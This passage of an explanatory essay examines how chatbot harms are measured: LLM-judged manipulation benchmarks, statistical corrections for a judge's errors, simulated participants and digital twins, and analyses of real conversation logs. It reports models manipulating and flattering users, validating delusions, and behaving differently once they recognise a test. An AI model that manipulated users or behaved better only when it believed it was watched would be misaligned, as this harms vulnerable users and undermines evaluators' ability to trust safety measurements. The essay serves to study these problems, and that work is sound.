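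Human ratings provide limited support for the scores. Fourteen annotators rated 1,680 of the conversations, and some gave totals from 0 to 120, while the judge's totals mostly stayed between 20 and 40. After the researchers rescaled the scores to remove differences in how each rater used the scale, the correlation between judge and humans was 0.459. This is strong evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation, which is weak support for the researchers' claim of "strong evidence" that the judge is reliable.

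For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to provoke six undesirable behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring the developer's own products or changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. They tested 14 models, took one reply to each prompt and found the behaviours in 48% of replies on average. Because they designed the prompts to provoke these behaviours, 48% isn't the rate in normal use. They used three models from different companies as judges, and found signs that the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models when judging whether they favoured their developer's products.

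CogManip relies on a single judge model, made by OpenAI. Of the five most capable models it compares, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 avoided a high manipulation score. Yue and colleagues suggest that better safety training may explain this. They may be right, but they would need to rescore the conversations with another company's model to rule out bias towards OpenAI's models.

### Correcting the judge's mistakes

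If a judge gives yes-or-no labels, researchers can correct its overall count without finding each mistake. To do this, they need its sensitivity, which is the share of manipulative replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless replies it lets through. They estimate both by having people label a sample of replies and comparing the judge's labels with theirs.

The judge's flags come from two sources, manipulative replies that it catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Therefore

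observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of replies, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. For 3,000 replies, the numbers are as follows.

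| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| Harmless | 136 | 2,584 | 2,720 |
| Total | 360 | 2,640 | 3,000 |

The judge misses a fifth of the manipulative replies but still overcounts them, because it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Harmless replies are so common that these errors make up more than a third of all flags.

This correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, not just its overall rate of agreement with humans. Kowal and colleagues report that their judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time. On a sample with equal numbers of attempts and non-attempts, a judge could reach 84% with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.73, or with the two figures reversed. If it then flagged 40% of new replies, the true rate would be 19% in the first case and 51% in the second. Kowal's team also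 tried five judges on GPT-4o's messages about plainly harmful acts and got attempt rates of 56–65% with the original simulated user. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one judge's errors, but all five could make the same error.

The corrected rate has its own margin of error, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 in the example came from only 100 harmless replies. The real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99, which would put the true rate between 4% and 14%. Narrowing that range would require labelling more harmless replies by hand, not testing more replies from the model.

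*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model. For example, two models might both manipulate in 10% of replies, and the judge might catch 80% of those replies from each model. If the second model writes more emotionally, the judge might wrongly flag 10% of its non-manipulative replies, compared with 5% of the first model's. The judge would then flag 12.5% of all the first model's replies and 17% of the second's. Researchers who corrected both figures using the first model's false-positive rate would get 10% and 16%, and wrongly conclude that the second model manipulates more often.

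### What the score stands for

Even a benchmark with a perfectly accurate judge can measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category that includes tests of harmlessness, but Bean and colleagues single it out as one where definitions are often contested.

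Which model DarkBench rates as more manipulative can depend on a definition the researchers chose before testing. One of the benchmark's six categories is whether the model will produce harmful content on request, such as advice for committing a crime, which is undesirable but doesn't manipulate the person asking. With all six categories included, GPT-4o has a slightly worse average than Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 55% to 53%. Without the harmful-content category, the averages calculated from the published figures are 50% for GPT-4o and 57% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

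Benchmark makers can reply that these faults are fixable. To improve benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers state what a benchmark leaves out, score distinct components separately, choose test items that represent the whole range of tasks and examine models' errors. They judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics despite some flaws, but ask for greater clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general. By the same standard, the Attempt to Persuade evaluation is a good measure of whether a model will follow an instruction to argue for something harmful, but would be a poor measure of how manipulative the model is with its users.

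The objection that a benchmark of harm should be checked against harm is harder to answer. Yue and colleagues try to make this check inside the benchmark. Their judge also rates how well the simulated user keeps its independent judgment, and they report a correlation of −0.89 between this rating and the manipulation score. But the correlation partly reflects how they set up the test, because the same judge produced both numbers and they told the simulated user that it should have a 30–60% chance of wavering when the AI targeted its weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues also found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, which is another reason not to treat such scores as measures of effect.

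A defender of benchmarks can accept all this and still want to test what the model does. If the developer's rule is that the model must never encourage a user to commit murder, a reply that does so breaks the rule whatever its effect on the user. A benchmark can therefore measure compliance with the rule without data on what happens to users.

### Leaked questions and saturated scores

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the benchmark, so a model can do well because it has seen the answers. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on new problems like those in GSM8K, which suggests that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They add that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. If everyone tries to improve their scores on a popular test, they will keep the techniques that suit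 that test.

A model may learn to behave well only on the published prompts of a harm benchmark. DarkBench's 660 prompts are public, and Kran and colleagues suggest that developers use the benchmark to train the unwanted behaviours out of their models. This training might make the models safer, but a low score on the same prompts afterwards would be weak evidence that it had.

The usual remedy is to keep some test items secret and compare results on the secret and public sets. A model that does much better on the public set has probably learned those items. Researchers can also generate new items for each round of testing, and Kowal's team released software that allows this.

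New items also help with saturation, which occurs when nearly all models score at the top or bottom of the scale, so the test no longer separates them. The harmless topics in the Attempt to Persuade evaluation were saturated from the start, since every model scored 100%. The plainly harmful topics did separate the models, though some models refused almost everything. A score of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If a model makes no attempts on 100 randomly chosen topics, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

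Replacing a benchmark's items makes progress harder to track. If a model's attempt rate rises from 5% on last year's topics to 20% on this year's, either the model has become worse or the new topics are more likely to elicit attempts. Researchers can distinguish the two by running both versions of the benchmark on the same models. Bean's team recommend reporting such comparisons whenever a new benchmark builds on an old one.

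### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model manipulates users in 10% of real conversations. It recognises 20% of test conversations as tests, doesn't manipulate anyone in those and acts as usual in the rest, so it scores 8%. The next version manipulates real users just as often but recognises 60% of the test conversations, so it scores 4%. Its developer would wrongly conclude that manipulation had halved. Adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't fix this, and neither would correcting for the judge's errors, since the judge labelled every reply correctly.

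Recent benchmarks contain clues that could reveal to a model that it is being tested. In CogManip, the tested model's prompt has sections headed "Your Hidden KPI" (key performance indicator, a business target) and "User Vulnerabilities", which few real products would include. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for help with harmful acts, the system prompt included a sentence announcing a research study on persuasion, and GPT-4o refused every time. The requests were blatant enough to explain the refusals, but the announcement could have contributed. Running the same requests with and without that sentence would show whether it did.

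Neither experiment set out to measure evaluation awareness. The CogManip results from 2026 show that the wording of a system prompt can change how manipulative a model is, at least for DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-5.4, the same wording changes made almost no difference to the simulated user's resistance. A model can respond differently to different instructions without suspecting a test, so these results show sensitivity to the prompt but not awareness of being tested.

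Benchmark makers can say that a bad result counts even if the model knew it was in a test, because a model that argues for murder in a test has shown that its safeguards can fail. This makes failures more informative than passes, although a model might also treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and write things that it wouldn't write to a real person. Recognizing the test could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

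A second reply is to look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. CogManip already collects a strategy note before each message, and a judge could search these notes for remarks about being tested. But the prompt instructs the model to note the user's state, whether the last approach worked and what to try next, so a model that had noticed the test would have no particular reason to mention it there.

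To test whether a prompt's artificial wording affects the score, researchers could take a scenario from CogManip, rewrite the prompt to resemble that of a real shopping assistant, keep the goal and the user the same, and compare the two manipulation rates. A large difference would show that it does. If there were no difference, the model might still be reacting to something both versions share, such as a simulated user who writes like a language model.

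## The case for simulated people: cheap, fast and harmless to run

CogManip and the Attempt to Persuade evaluation use a language model to play the user, mainly to supply the other side of the conversation. Some researchers would go further and use a language model to estimate what a human study would measure, such as how many people would believe a false claim or how far an argument would shift their opinion.

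In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulating participants because studies of people are expensive, draw too heavily on rich Western countries, and leave out people who decline to take part. They estimate that simulating the data for most experiments would have cost tens of dollars in 2024. Simulation might also help with questions that no experiment can answer, such as what would have happened under a different government policy.

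For now, they recommend simulation for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. This is a more modest claim than their paper's title might suggest. Suppose a company has 50 possible wordings for a warning that its chatbot makes mistakes. Testing them all against a group shown no warning, with 400 people per group, would take 20,400 people. If a simulation picked out the five most promising, the human trial would need only 2,400. The simulation would only have to get a good warning onto the shortlist, without showing how well each one works.

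The ethical argument for simulation is that it spares real people from harmful experiments. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) criticize current simulations in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, but they list among the attractions that a language model can go through harmful scenarios "without ethical risk". To test how people respond to bad advice, researchers aren't allowed to tell a parent that a dangerous fever is safe, or have a chatbot urge a lonely teenager to drop his friends. They can put both situations to a language model without endangering a child. This argument assumes that the model itself can't be harmed. Anthis and colleagues ask whether more humanlike systems might one day deserve an ethics review.

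### How to build a simulated person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican, asks the survey question, and repeats this with other profiles in the proportions found in the population. To simulate an experiment, the researcher shows the message being tested to some of the profiles and compares their answers with those of the rest. The same profile can go through both conditions, which is impossible with a person, but the difference is only the model's prediction of an effect.

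Anthis and colleagues warn that a demographic label may steer the model towards text about a group, such as a blog post on race, rather than what its members would say. They suggest asking the model to predict, as an outside expert, how such people would respond. They expect this to work better as developers train models more heavily to be assistants.

A digital twin is a model that imitates one particular person from a long record of what that person has said. Peng's team put each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt. Other researchers use interview transcripts. The model doesn't change, so it must be given the record each time.

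Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on real people's answers, which makes those answers more probable. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and found that predictions improved even for studies that weren't in the training data.

Fine-tuning can help most on questions close to the training data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a small fine-tuned model that can run on a laptop. On the kinds of survey it had trained on, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, however, the small model was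 further from the real spread of answers than the two Claude models. To match that spread, 4.7% of its answers would have had to move to a different option, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the Claude models.

### Five obstacles and some remedies

Anthis and colleagues name five problems that simulations must overcome: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and poor generalisation.

One example of the lack of diversity is a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and wins that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more and had a median of 17. One remedy is to give the model richer material about each person. Another is to raise the model's "temperature", which makes its choice of words more random. A third is to adjust the model's internal activity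 along a direction associated with a trait such as conservatism.

Bias here means systematic error about a particular group, not social prejudice. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may represent half of all chief executives as women, when men run about 90% of Fortune 500 companies. That kind of fairness would make the simulation less accurate. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend correcting only the biases that reduce accuracy, and describing each simulated person with varied details of their life instead of a label.

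Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, so simulated people can be more trusting and cooperative than real ones. This is especially a problem in studies of persuasion, because a simulated participant who agrees to please the researcher looks just like one who has been convinced. Asking the model for an expert forecast of how people would respond may reduce the problem, as may further training that undoes some of its agreeableness.

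The remaining two problems, alienness and generalisation, are harder. Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" to mean that a model can match human answers through processes unlike human thought, so the match may break down on closer inspection. In personality questionnaires, for example, models reproduce broad patterns but do worse on individual items. Generalisation means staying accurate on questions, places and populations that researchers haven't already studied. The proposed remedies for both are mostly further research: simulating the underlying features of a person, developing better theories of how models behave, and repeating the tests as models improve.

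### Predicting experiments

The best-known result in favour of simulation comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans of various backgrounds would respond to the materials, and the predicted effect for each comparison was the difference in simulated responses between conditions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85.

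After adjustment for sampling error in the human data, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the experimental results was 0.91. Anthis and colleagues report this as 91% of the variation in effects, but the share of variation is the square of the correlation, or about 83%. Laypeople who forecast the results reached 0.84 on the same adjusted measure, so the results were evidently not very hard to guess.

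A correlation also doesn't show whether the predictions are the right size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. The team's revised analysis, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again finds strong correlations but systematic overestimates. The predicted effects were about twice the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley's account of the paper. The German newspaper taz reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* ("Can AI predict how people behave?") that human forecasters made the same mistake.

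An overestimate of this size would undermine a pilot study. If a researcher recruits 400 people per group because she expects an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, she has only a 29% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1, and may well conclude that a harmful message is harmless.

GPT-4's correlations were also lower outside the main set of experiments, on 15 megastudies (large studies that test many interventions at once), though they were similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Anthis and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis found low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. Bickley reports that accuracy in the *Nature* analysis was somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

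Another way to score a simulation is to count how many published findings it reproduces. In *Can AI replace human subjects?* (2024), Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 154 psychology experiments from leading journals, covering 618 main effects and 138 interactions. A main effect is the average effect of a treatment, while an interaction occurs when that effect depends on something else, such as who receives the treatment. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites later figures from the same group of 73–81% for main effects and 46–63% for interactions.

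The gap was wider in research on the effects of media. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions also replicate poorly when researchers repeat a study with new people, so some of these failures may be due to unreliable original findings. The weakness still matters for safety, because a chatbot harming vulnerable users more than others would be an interaction.

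The success with main effects is less impressive than it looks. Journals mostly publish effects that researchers found, so a program that always predicted the expected effect would reproduce most of them. Such a program would be wrong when there was no effect, and Cui's simulations often made the same mistake, giving statistically significant results when the human study had found nothing. They also tended to exaggerate real effects and were less reliable on charged subjects such as race and gender.

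Suppose researchers simulate 100 manipulative tactics, 20 of which work on people. If the simulation flags 80% of the tactics that work and half of those that don't, it will flag 56 tactics, of which only 16 work. These results would be a poor basis for announcing a danger, but they would be more useful for deciding what to test on people, since only four of the 44 discarded tactics work.

### Copying particular people

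A digital twin faces a stricter test, because its answers should match those of one known person. Joon Sung Park's team at Stanford recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks. Because people's answers vary, the researchers measured each twin's accuracy relative to the person's own consistency. In the 2024 version of the study, twins based on GPT-4o predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own.

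Park, Zou and colleagues have since revised the study as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the main model. The last column of the table shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy.

| How the answer was predicted | Survey answers correct | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
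| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on both | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

As the first row shows, giving everyone the most popular answer already scores 75% on the relative scale, and a demographic prompt adds almost nothing. The interview closes half the gap between that baseline and a person's own consistency, and adding survey answers closes two thirds of it. The interview and survey answers therefore provide real information about individuals, but much less than "85%" or "92%" implies.

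The twins did worse in the economic games. Those with the fullest records were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. A two-hour interview therefore gave the model some help in predicting a person's survey answers, but none in predicting their choices in the games.

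In the five experiments, simulations from demographic prompts overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the most detailed twins by 4.9. In one experiment, which had no detectable effect on people, the demographic simulation and the twins built only from survey answers produced significant effects in opposite directions. The interview twins correctly showed no significant effect, but with only five experiments, the good result for interviews could be luck.

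In a broader test of their twins, Peng and colleagues asked people who had already answered the 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share misinformation. They then put the same questions to the twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. The twins' accuracy, defined as one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length, was 0.748. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

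The twins' answers captured differences between people somewhat better. Their correlation with people's actual answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Correlation can be higher even when accuracy is no better. If two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7, a demographic prompt might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

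Twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng's team calculate that a sample of roughly ten real people would come about as close. Running more twins wouldn't narrow the gap, because it comes from the model. Some errors had a consistent direction. For instance, the twins were more accepting than people of algorithms in hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive, which is a concern for anyone using them to study harm from technology.

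The two studies probably disagree partly because their questions differed. Park's twins answered standard attitude questions, and people had already answered about one in ten of these outright in their interviews. Peng's twins faced many situations unlike those in their records. The model may matter too. Peng's twins answered more like a model with no information about anyone than like the person they simulated, whereas Park's fullest twins matched their person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%. Peng's data are public, so someone could run twins based on Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 164 outcomes and see how much of the difference remains. Newer models alone may not remove it, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1 in Peng's tests.

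In July 2025, Anthis told Stanford's news service (2025) that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. Park's revised results support this for survey answers, especially when the model is given both an interview and survey data, but not for the size of experimental effects, which even the best of these twins overestimated nearly fivefold.

### Prediction or memory

Published experiments can leak into training data just as benchmark questions can, so a model that reproduces a famous experiment may only be repeating the published result. Hewitt's team checked for this with unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The adjusted correlation for those studies was 0.94, slightly higher than in the main set. The *Nature* analysis also found that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training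 data ended.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't retrieving the answers from its training data. It doesn't show that the model can predict behaviour unlike anything in the literature, because a new experiment on, say, a vaccination message resembles many older ones. Peng and colleagues found signs that predictions do depend on this resemblance. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version that Peng's team designed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a later analysis of digital twins, also acknowledges that its classic tasks may have appeared in the models' training data.

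Researchers can also check whether models answer as people do by rewording a familiar test. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the wording slightly but in ways that greatly altered the meaning. The models' answers then diverged from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments. They conclude that researchers should validate a model against human answers for every new application. Doing so would remove much of the saving in time and money.

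Anthis and colleagues accept that novel data are the most direct test, and found only three studies that had used them. One was Hewitt's. Another had some success in reproducing the partisan split over COVID-19 policy with a model whose training data ended in October 2019. In the third, simulations did badly at predicting what people would pay for unfamiliar products, such as toothpaste in odd flavours. Anthis and colleagues would like researchers to register a simulation's predictions, alongside forecasts by human experts, before collecting human data. They also point out that Hewitt's team didn't report how GPT-4 did on the results that human forecasters got wrong, which is where a simulation would be most useful.

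The ethical argument for simulation has the same problem. If an experiment can't ethically be run on people, there are no human results to compare with the simulated ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest checking parts of such a simulation with feasible studies. For example, researchers could test whether simulated parents believe harmless errors as readily as real parents do, and assume that the same holds for dangerous errors.

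Peng's results give a reason to doubt that assumption. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, whatever their human counterparts knew. A model playing a worried parent may therefore use medical knowledge that the parent lacks and reject a wrong figure that she would believe. Safety training can also make the model refuse to play a part in a harmful scenario. Direct comparisons of how simulated and real people respond to a chatbot would show how serious these errors are.

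A good simulation can also be misused. The *Nature* paper tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective existing ones.

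## The case for observing real use: rare and slow harms show only there

Researchers aren't allowed to give parents bad medical advice to see what happens, but some parents get it from AI in ordinary use. Field researchers don't cause the harm they record, so they can study events that no ethics committee would let an experimenter produce.

Experimenters also keep the stakes low and the exposure short. In the UK AI Security Institute's advice trial, for example, the filter on harmful replies protected participants but also removed much of what a safety researcher would want to observe. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year, perhaps while ill or recently bereaved, is unlikely to sign up for a study on a crowd-working platform, and a short experiment can't reproduce a year of such use.

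### Why numbers matter

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them develops a delusion. If the true rate were 0.3%, a trial of that size would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial therefore does not rule out a rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 cases among 100 million users. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit. If there are no cases among n people, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n.

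It takes far more people to show that a chatbot makes a rare harm more common. Suppose the harm affects 0.1% of people without the chatbot and 0.2% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 people.

The middle bracket reflects how much the number of cases in each group varies by chance. The trial would need 47,000 people in all, more than four times as many as DeepMind recruited for its nine experiments combined. Researchers would expect to find about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. A company with millions of users already has records on this scale.

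### From a chat log to a rate

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, to study what they call disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically her own, or act against her values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

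A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. "Reality distortion potential", for example, means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, which is one step before the user actually adopts them.

The conversations were a random sample, so the results, unlike those from a sample of complaints, can represent Claude's consumer traffic that week. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on four-point scales. Two of the scales, somewhat shortened, follow.

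| Rating | Reality distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | User stays in control; AI helps with technical or low-stakes tasks |
| Mild | AI flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | User asks for input on small decisions |
| Moderate | AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | User regularly hands over some significant decisions |
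| Severe | AI confirms delusions or invents information | User hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The reality distortion scale mostly measures the AI's behavior, while the action distortion scale measures the user's. A conversation could therefore be rated as having "severe" reality distortion potential even if the user dismisses an invented fact.

The researchers also rated four conditions they expected to make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

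To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio. A model summarises the relevant behaviour in each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group, with illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotations. Researchers can read these descriptions without reading anyone's chat. But the descriptions are several steps removed from what people wrote, and the team noticed during development that some weren't faithful to the transcripts.

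The descriptions helped expose one error. The model was supposed to find users who treated the AI as an authority, but it also flagged users who did the opposite and made the AI call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern in the group.

People also labelled a set of conversations to check the models. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-point scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so it would do very well on any set with few severe cases. The figure therefore doesn't show how reliably the model separates severe conversations from moderate ones.

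### What the Claude conversations contained

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

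An average over all traffic doesn't show where the problem is concentrated. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers used Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if Claude treated people with relationship troubles exactly as before.

In the worst conversations about what was real, Claude told users who believed they were being watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them, which few benchmark designers would have thought to test for.

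The researchers also found signs that the potential had become real, for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had validated. Others had sent messages Claude drafted and came back to say they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these two rates are probably lower bounds, since someone can regret a message without telling the chatbot, or never realise that a belief is false. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would make the estimates too high. The published interval for reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. With 1.5 million conversations, the larger uncertainty is whether the model labelled them correctly.

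User ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average only where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss users who were misled but satisfied.

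The same set runs from late 2024 to late 2025, and the share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, partly because it was gradual. People may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about. If 100 ratings include 5 disempowering conversations, and better models halve the number of ratings to 50 without affecting those 5, the rate doubles from 5% to 10% although nothing has become worse. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude.

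### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) counts users and messages rather than conversations. Its estimates are for people active in a given week.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
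| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap. A random sample of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including nobody from the first group.

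OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that one confirms the other. Anthropic's figure is the share of conversations in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, regardless of the user's state of mind, while OpenAI's is the share of users who seemed unwell, regardless of how the AI replied. The units also differ in that a single alarming message adds a user to OpenAI's weekly count, however many ordinary messages she sends.

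OpenAI's figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been ill without it, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. Without a comparison group, researchers can't distinguish these users from any the chatbot made ill. The estimates do show how many people might be affected if ChatGPT handled a crisis badly.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in ordinary use, compared with the 15 August version. The estimate does not measure how users fared afterwards. Deciding which replies are satisfactory is also difficult. Clinicians who rated replies to users in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

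### False alarms when harm is rare

OpenAI warns that a system has to tolerate some false alarms if it is to find a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and correctly passes 99% of the rest. In a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
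| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. A researcher who counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Screening in two stages, as Anthropic did, can help. If a first classifier keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and discards 95% of the harmless ones, 900 harmful and 49,950 harmless conversations remain. The classifier from the table then flags 810 of the harmful ones and about 500 of the harmless ones, so 62% of the conversations it flags are harmful. Together, the two stages miss 19% of the harmful conversations, compared with 10% for the single classifier. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both are models from the same company.

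Anthropic reports that its classifiers marked only 0.076% of all conversations as severe. Even if every one of those marks was wrong, the classifiers correctly left unmarked more than 99.9% of the conversations that weren't severe. They clearly raise false alarms less often than the classifier in the table. But if they wrongly marked just 0.04% of all conversations, more than half of the conversations they marked as severe would be mistakes.

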